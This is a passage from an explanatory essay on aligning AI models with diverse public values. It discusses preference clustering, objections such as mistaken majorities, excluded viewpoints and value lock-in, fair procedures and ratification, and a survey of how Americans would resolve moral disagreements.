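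By this standard, the participants in OpenAI's public-input exercise supplied evidence about their views but had no authority, because the company could still reject the changes that came out of the exercise. Collective Constitutional AI came closer to giving its participants authority, although it invited only people who already followed the subject.

Clustering gives a developer another way to keep control. If its staff try 50 combinations of settings and keep the grouping they like best, the result reflects their choice, even though every vote came from the public. The developer could avoid this by publishing the settings before anyone votes, or by letting an independent body choose them.

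Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality that a developer wants to train, since no single role suits them all. A set of reference preferences might then have authority over some of a model's answers but not others. In one of Coyne's examples, a chatbot is asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. The question has a correct answer, but Coyne argues that the public should decide whether the chatbot may refuse to give it. Developers must still decide how to weigh one quality against another, and Coyne says they can ask whether that decision, too, calls for extension, evidence or authority.

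### A centre that nobody holds

The first objection to reference preferences is that a cluster's centre may be a view that no member holds, like the shared centre at 4.55 in the example about restricting cars.

The average can even be incoherent when questions are linked. Suppose a cluster has three members. One wants more buses and would raise taxes to pay for them. Another wants more buses and would cut spending on parks instead. The third wants no new buses, no tax rise and no cuts. Each view is consistent, but a principle that follows the majority on each question would support more buses but rule out both ways of paying for them.

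Using a real person's statement avoids this, since at least one person found the combination acceptable. But the statement may include details that matter only to its author. It also doesn't help people whom the algorithm put in the wrong cluster. In the car example, a statement from one of the 45 people at 4 would be further from the ten people at 7 than the average is.

How serious the objection is depends on the raters' role. If they supply evidence about opinion, an average that no rater holds can still predict what people will say. If they exercise authority, the average might be acceptable as a compromise, just as a law can be legitimate without being any legislator's first choice. But legislators vote on the final text of a law. The developer can ask a cluster's members whether they accept a statement, but how many must accept it before it binds those who refuse is an ethical question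 that their answers can't settle.

### Popular views can be wrong

A more basic objection is that the clusters may accurately represent views that are mistaken or unjust. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that we can't work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe. Some people want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little because they think they can't hope for more. If such people form a cluster, a reference preference that represents them accurately would lead the model to give them less.

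More data helps only if people's errors are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because the question misleads most people in the same way, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding people lowers that chance further. Training adds to the problem, because a model that learns to win approval also learns to give the wrong answers that people approve of.

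Clustering helps if only some people hold a mistaken value, because the developer can see that there are two camps and ask each for its reasons. If everybody holds it, every cluster has the same fault. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that would apply this worry to humanity as a whole, by using the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether they are reliable. For example, people may care more about their own group than about strangers because this helped their ancestors survive, and not because strangers matter less. Even a perfectly representative sample of the world's population would then share that bias.

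The obvious reply is that the alternative to the public's judgment is usually the developer's, and a company's staff can be mistaken too. Gabriel adds a deeper reply, drawn from the philosopher John Rawls. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination.

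Some of this dispute is about facts. If most people approve of an unsafe dose of a drug, doctors can show that the majority is wrong, and the developer should follow the doctors. But no experiment will show whether most people are wrong about eating meat. Even if they are wrong, it is a further ethical question whether being right entitles a developer to overrule them.

### Which viewpoints to exclude

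Some people's views deny that others should count. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum discussion, points out that some anti-natalists and eco-extremists advocate human extinction and would call an AI aligned only if it shared this aim. A sample large enough to include small religious communities will include such people too. Gabriel asks whether a model should learn from everyone's behaviour or whether developers should leave out the manifestly unethical and unreasonable, and how anyone should decide.

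Removing statistical outliers, as Halpern and colleagues' theorem allows, would tend to exclude a peaceful religious minority and keep a majority that wanted to silence it, even though the method seems to avoid the moral judgment.

Sorensen and colleagues' test of reasonableness doesn't solve this either, because a view can pass it by being popular. Gabriel wants a process that includes everyone willing to cooperate, and he starts from the idea that people are free and equal. Under a test based on his argument, a view would qualify if its holders could live with others on terms that treat both as equals. The peaceful minority's view would qualify however few people held it, but the majority's wish to silence them would not.

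Such a test is open to abuse, because someone has to apply it and people in power have often called their critics unreasonable. It can also exclude too much: if it rules out preferences about how others behave because they can restrict those people's freedom, it also rules out the preferences behind laws against assault. And the test isn't neutral, because a participant who believes that some people are worth less than others has no reason to accept it. An outlier test is at least predictable, and nobody has to defend a judgment about which beliefs are decent.

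One participant in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* proposed using international human rights law, which no single developer wrote, as a limit. Another replied that governments enforce this law so weakly that an AI following it rigidly would change the world a great deal. Gabriel finds wide support for rights against violence and interference, but these rule out only some actions and give little guidance on what else a model should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

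The step at which a developer excludes a view also matters. Dropping a person from the sample discards their opinions on everything, including medical advice and the tone of an answer. It also makes the raters less representative, which matters if they are supposed to have authority. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping everyone in the sample and rejecting particular principles, and can then publish which ones it rejected and why.

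### Fixing the values of the present

A set of reference preferences records what people thought when the developer asked them. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note a long-standing concern that technology can "lock in" values and relationships of authority. Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar errors.

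New moral views usually start with few supporters, and clustering tends to represent small groups poorly. If 1% of people hold a view and that share doubles every five years, it will take about 18 years before proportional fairness entitles them to one of eight centres. In the meantime, a model trained on those centres may be telling millions of users that the view is wrong, which could slow or stop its growth.

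A developer can repeat the sampling every few years and watch for small clusters that are growing. It can also train the model to say that a claim is unpopular or disputed without steering users away from it, and to reason from an unusual premise when a user wants to. Someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong could then work out what follows without defending the premise in every conversation. Repeated sampling is less useful if people have meanwhile adopted the model's opinions, since the new sample would partly measure the old model's influence. A developer could study how strong that influence is and whether heavy users' values change faster than other people's.

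There is also a case for letting past preferences constrain a model after opinion changes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares a model's training data to the precedents that constrain judges. Precedent stops a judge from departing too far from earlier decisions, but when it doesn't settle a case, the judge can turn to considerations such as justice and policy. A model that followed every swing in opinion could stop protecting a minority as soon as the majority lost sympathy for that group. People who agree about how fast opinion is changing can still disagree about how quickly a model should follow it.

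### Fair principles instead of shared values

These objections have led some researchers to start from a fair procedure instead of people's existing views. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can all regard as fair. He describes three ways to look for them.

One way is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are his leading example. Some people defend them because they believe life is sacred, and others because these rights reduce suffering. Another way is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to combine people's views through voting and discussion.

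Behind a veil of ignorance, a person doesn't know which cluster they will belong to, so they have a reason to care about even the smallest. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might want AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off, which resembles the max-min rule. A person willing to gamble might prefer the highest average. But nobody chooses behind the veil, so someone has to work out what people would choose, and a sceptic may ask why an imaginary agreement should bind anyone.

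Agreement on principles can also hide disagreement about their meaning. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial differences in how people interpreted them. According to Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, the principles conflict or don't favour either response in a substantial share of preference data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters who must use their judgment in such cases to judges, and argues that current methods give them too much discretion and too little scrutiny. The paper's warning about "alignment-washing", a false appearance of ethical compliance, applies to fairly chosen principles as much as to clustered ones. If a fair process produces the principle "be respectful" but 40 contractors decide what counts as respectful, the contractors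 have much of the power.

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025), a talk based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, defends a later version of the argument, in which the principles that fair processes produce are the right target for alignment because developers can justify them publicly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, another talk, builds on the 2020 paper and argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. This challenges any method that considers only how many people hold each preference. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the university chatbot, the students who need a Pell Grant are a minority, but their claim to hear about it is much stronger than the other students' claim to a shorter answer. Clustering can identify the two groups without showing whose claim is stronger.

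### Deliberation and ratification

Public deliberation would let people hear arguments and learn facts before anyone counts their views. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the best principles would probably come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. Deliberation could correct some shared errors that a larger sample would repeat, and it gives people with unusual experiences a chance to explain them. Moral Graph Elicitation includes a little deliberation, since participants read two values before judging which is wiser. But confident speakers can dominate a discussion, and people who hold an unpopular view may stop defending it without changing their minds. A developer could cluster people's views before and after the discussion, then ask the members of any cluster that vanished whether an argument had persuaded them.

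The last step is ratification, in which the people a principle is supposed to represent vote on its final wording and can reject it. Gabriel argues that voting can make principles legitimate as well as justified, because people have actively endorsed them. He also wants principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice, which suggests holding a second vote once participants have read the trained model's answers.

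A vote within each cluster isn't enough to protect a minority that the algorithm has merged with a larger group. In the example about cars, the 45 people at 4 make up 82% of their cluster, so they could approve a principle over the objections of all ten people at 7, even if approval required 80%. The developer would have to ask the people who voted no whether they shared a reason, and give them their own cluster if they did. Each cluster might also approve its own principle but reject the rule for combining it with the others, so the whole population needs a vote on that rule.

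### How Americans would settle moral disagreements

All of these alternatives assume that people who disagree about a moral question can still agree on a way to settle it. In 2022, researchers tested this assumption with about 1,000 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The sample was not nationally representative.

The participants disagreed strongly on several of the eight moral questions. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Their answers fell into two blocks of related beliefs, which the researchers suspected were conservative and progressive, though they hadn't asked about politics. Most of those who did not consider abortion immoral said they would keep that view even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. This suggests the dispute is not mainly about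 whether the fetus is conscious, although a different fact might have changed more minds. More than 80% of participants thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change a moral belief in the next ten years.

The researchers then described seven sources of good social policy, including an elected government, a debate between well-intentioned experts, long thought, and the agreement of one's friends and family. On average, participants approved of all seven. The researchers also asked them to imagine a future society of intelligent, educated and well-meaning people in which each source led to the opposite of their own view on abortion. Average approval fell, but it stayed positive for every source except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular choice overall.

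This is mild evidence that people would accept a procedure that went against them. Participants tended to expect every method to produce results closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly also approved more, though the correlations were below 0.5. People also tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, and accepting a hypothetical loss is easier than accepting a real one. The averages don't show whether some group would have rejected every method. The researchers also didn't ask about AI, so someone who would accept an elected government's decision on abortion might still object to a chatbot that applied it.
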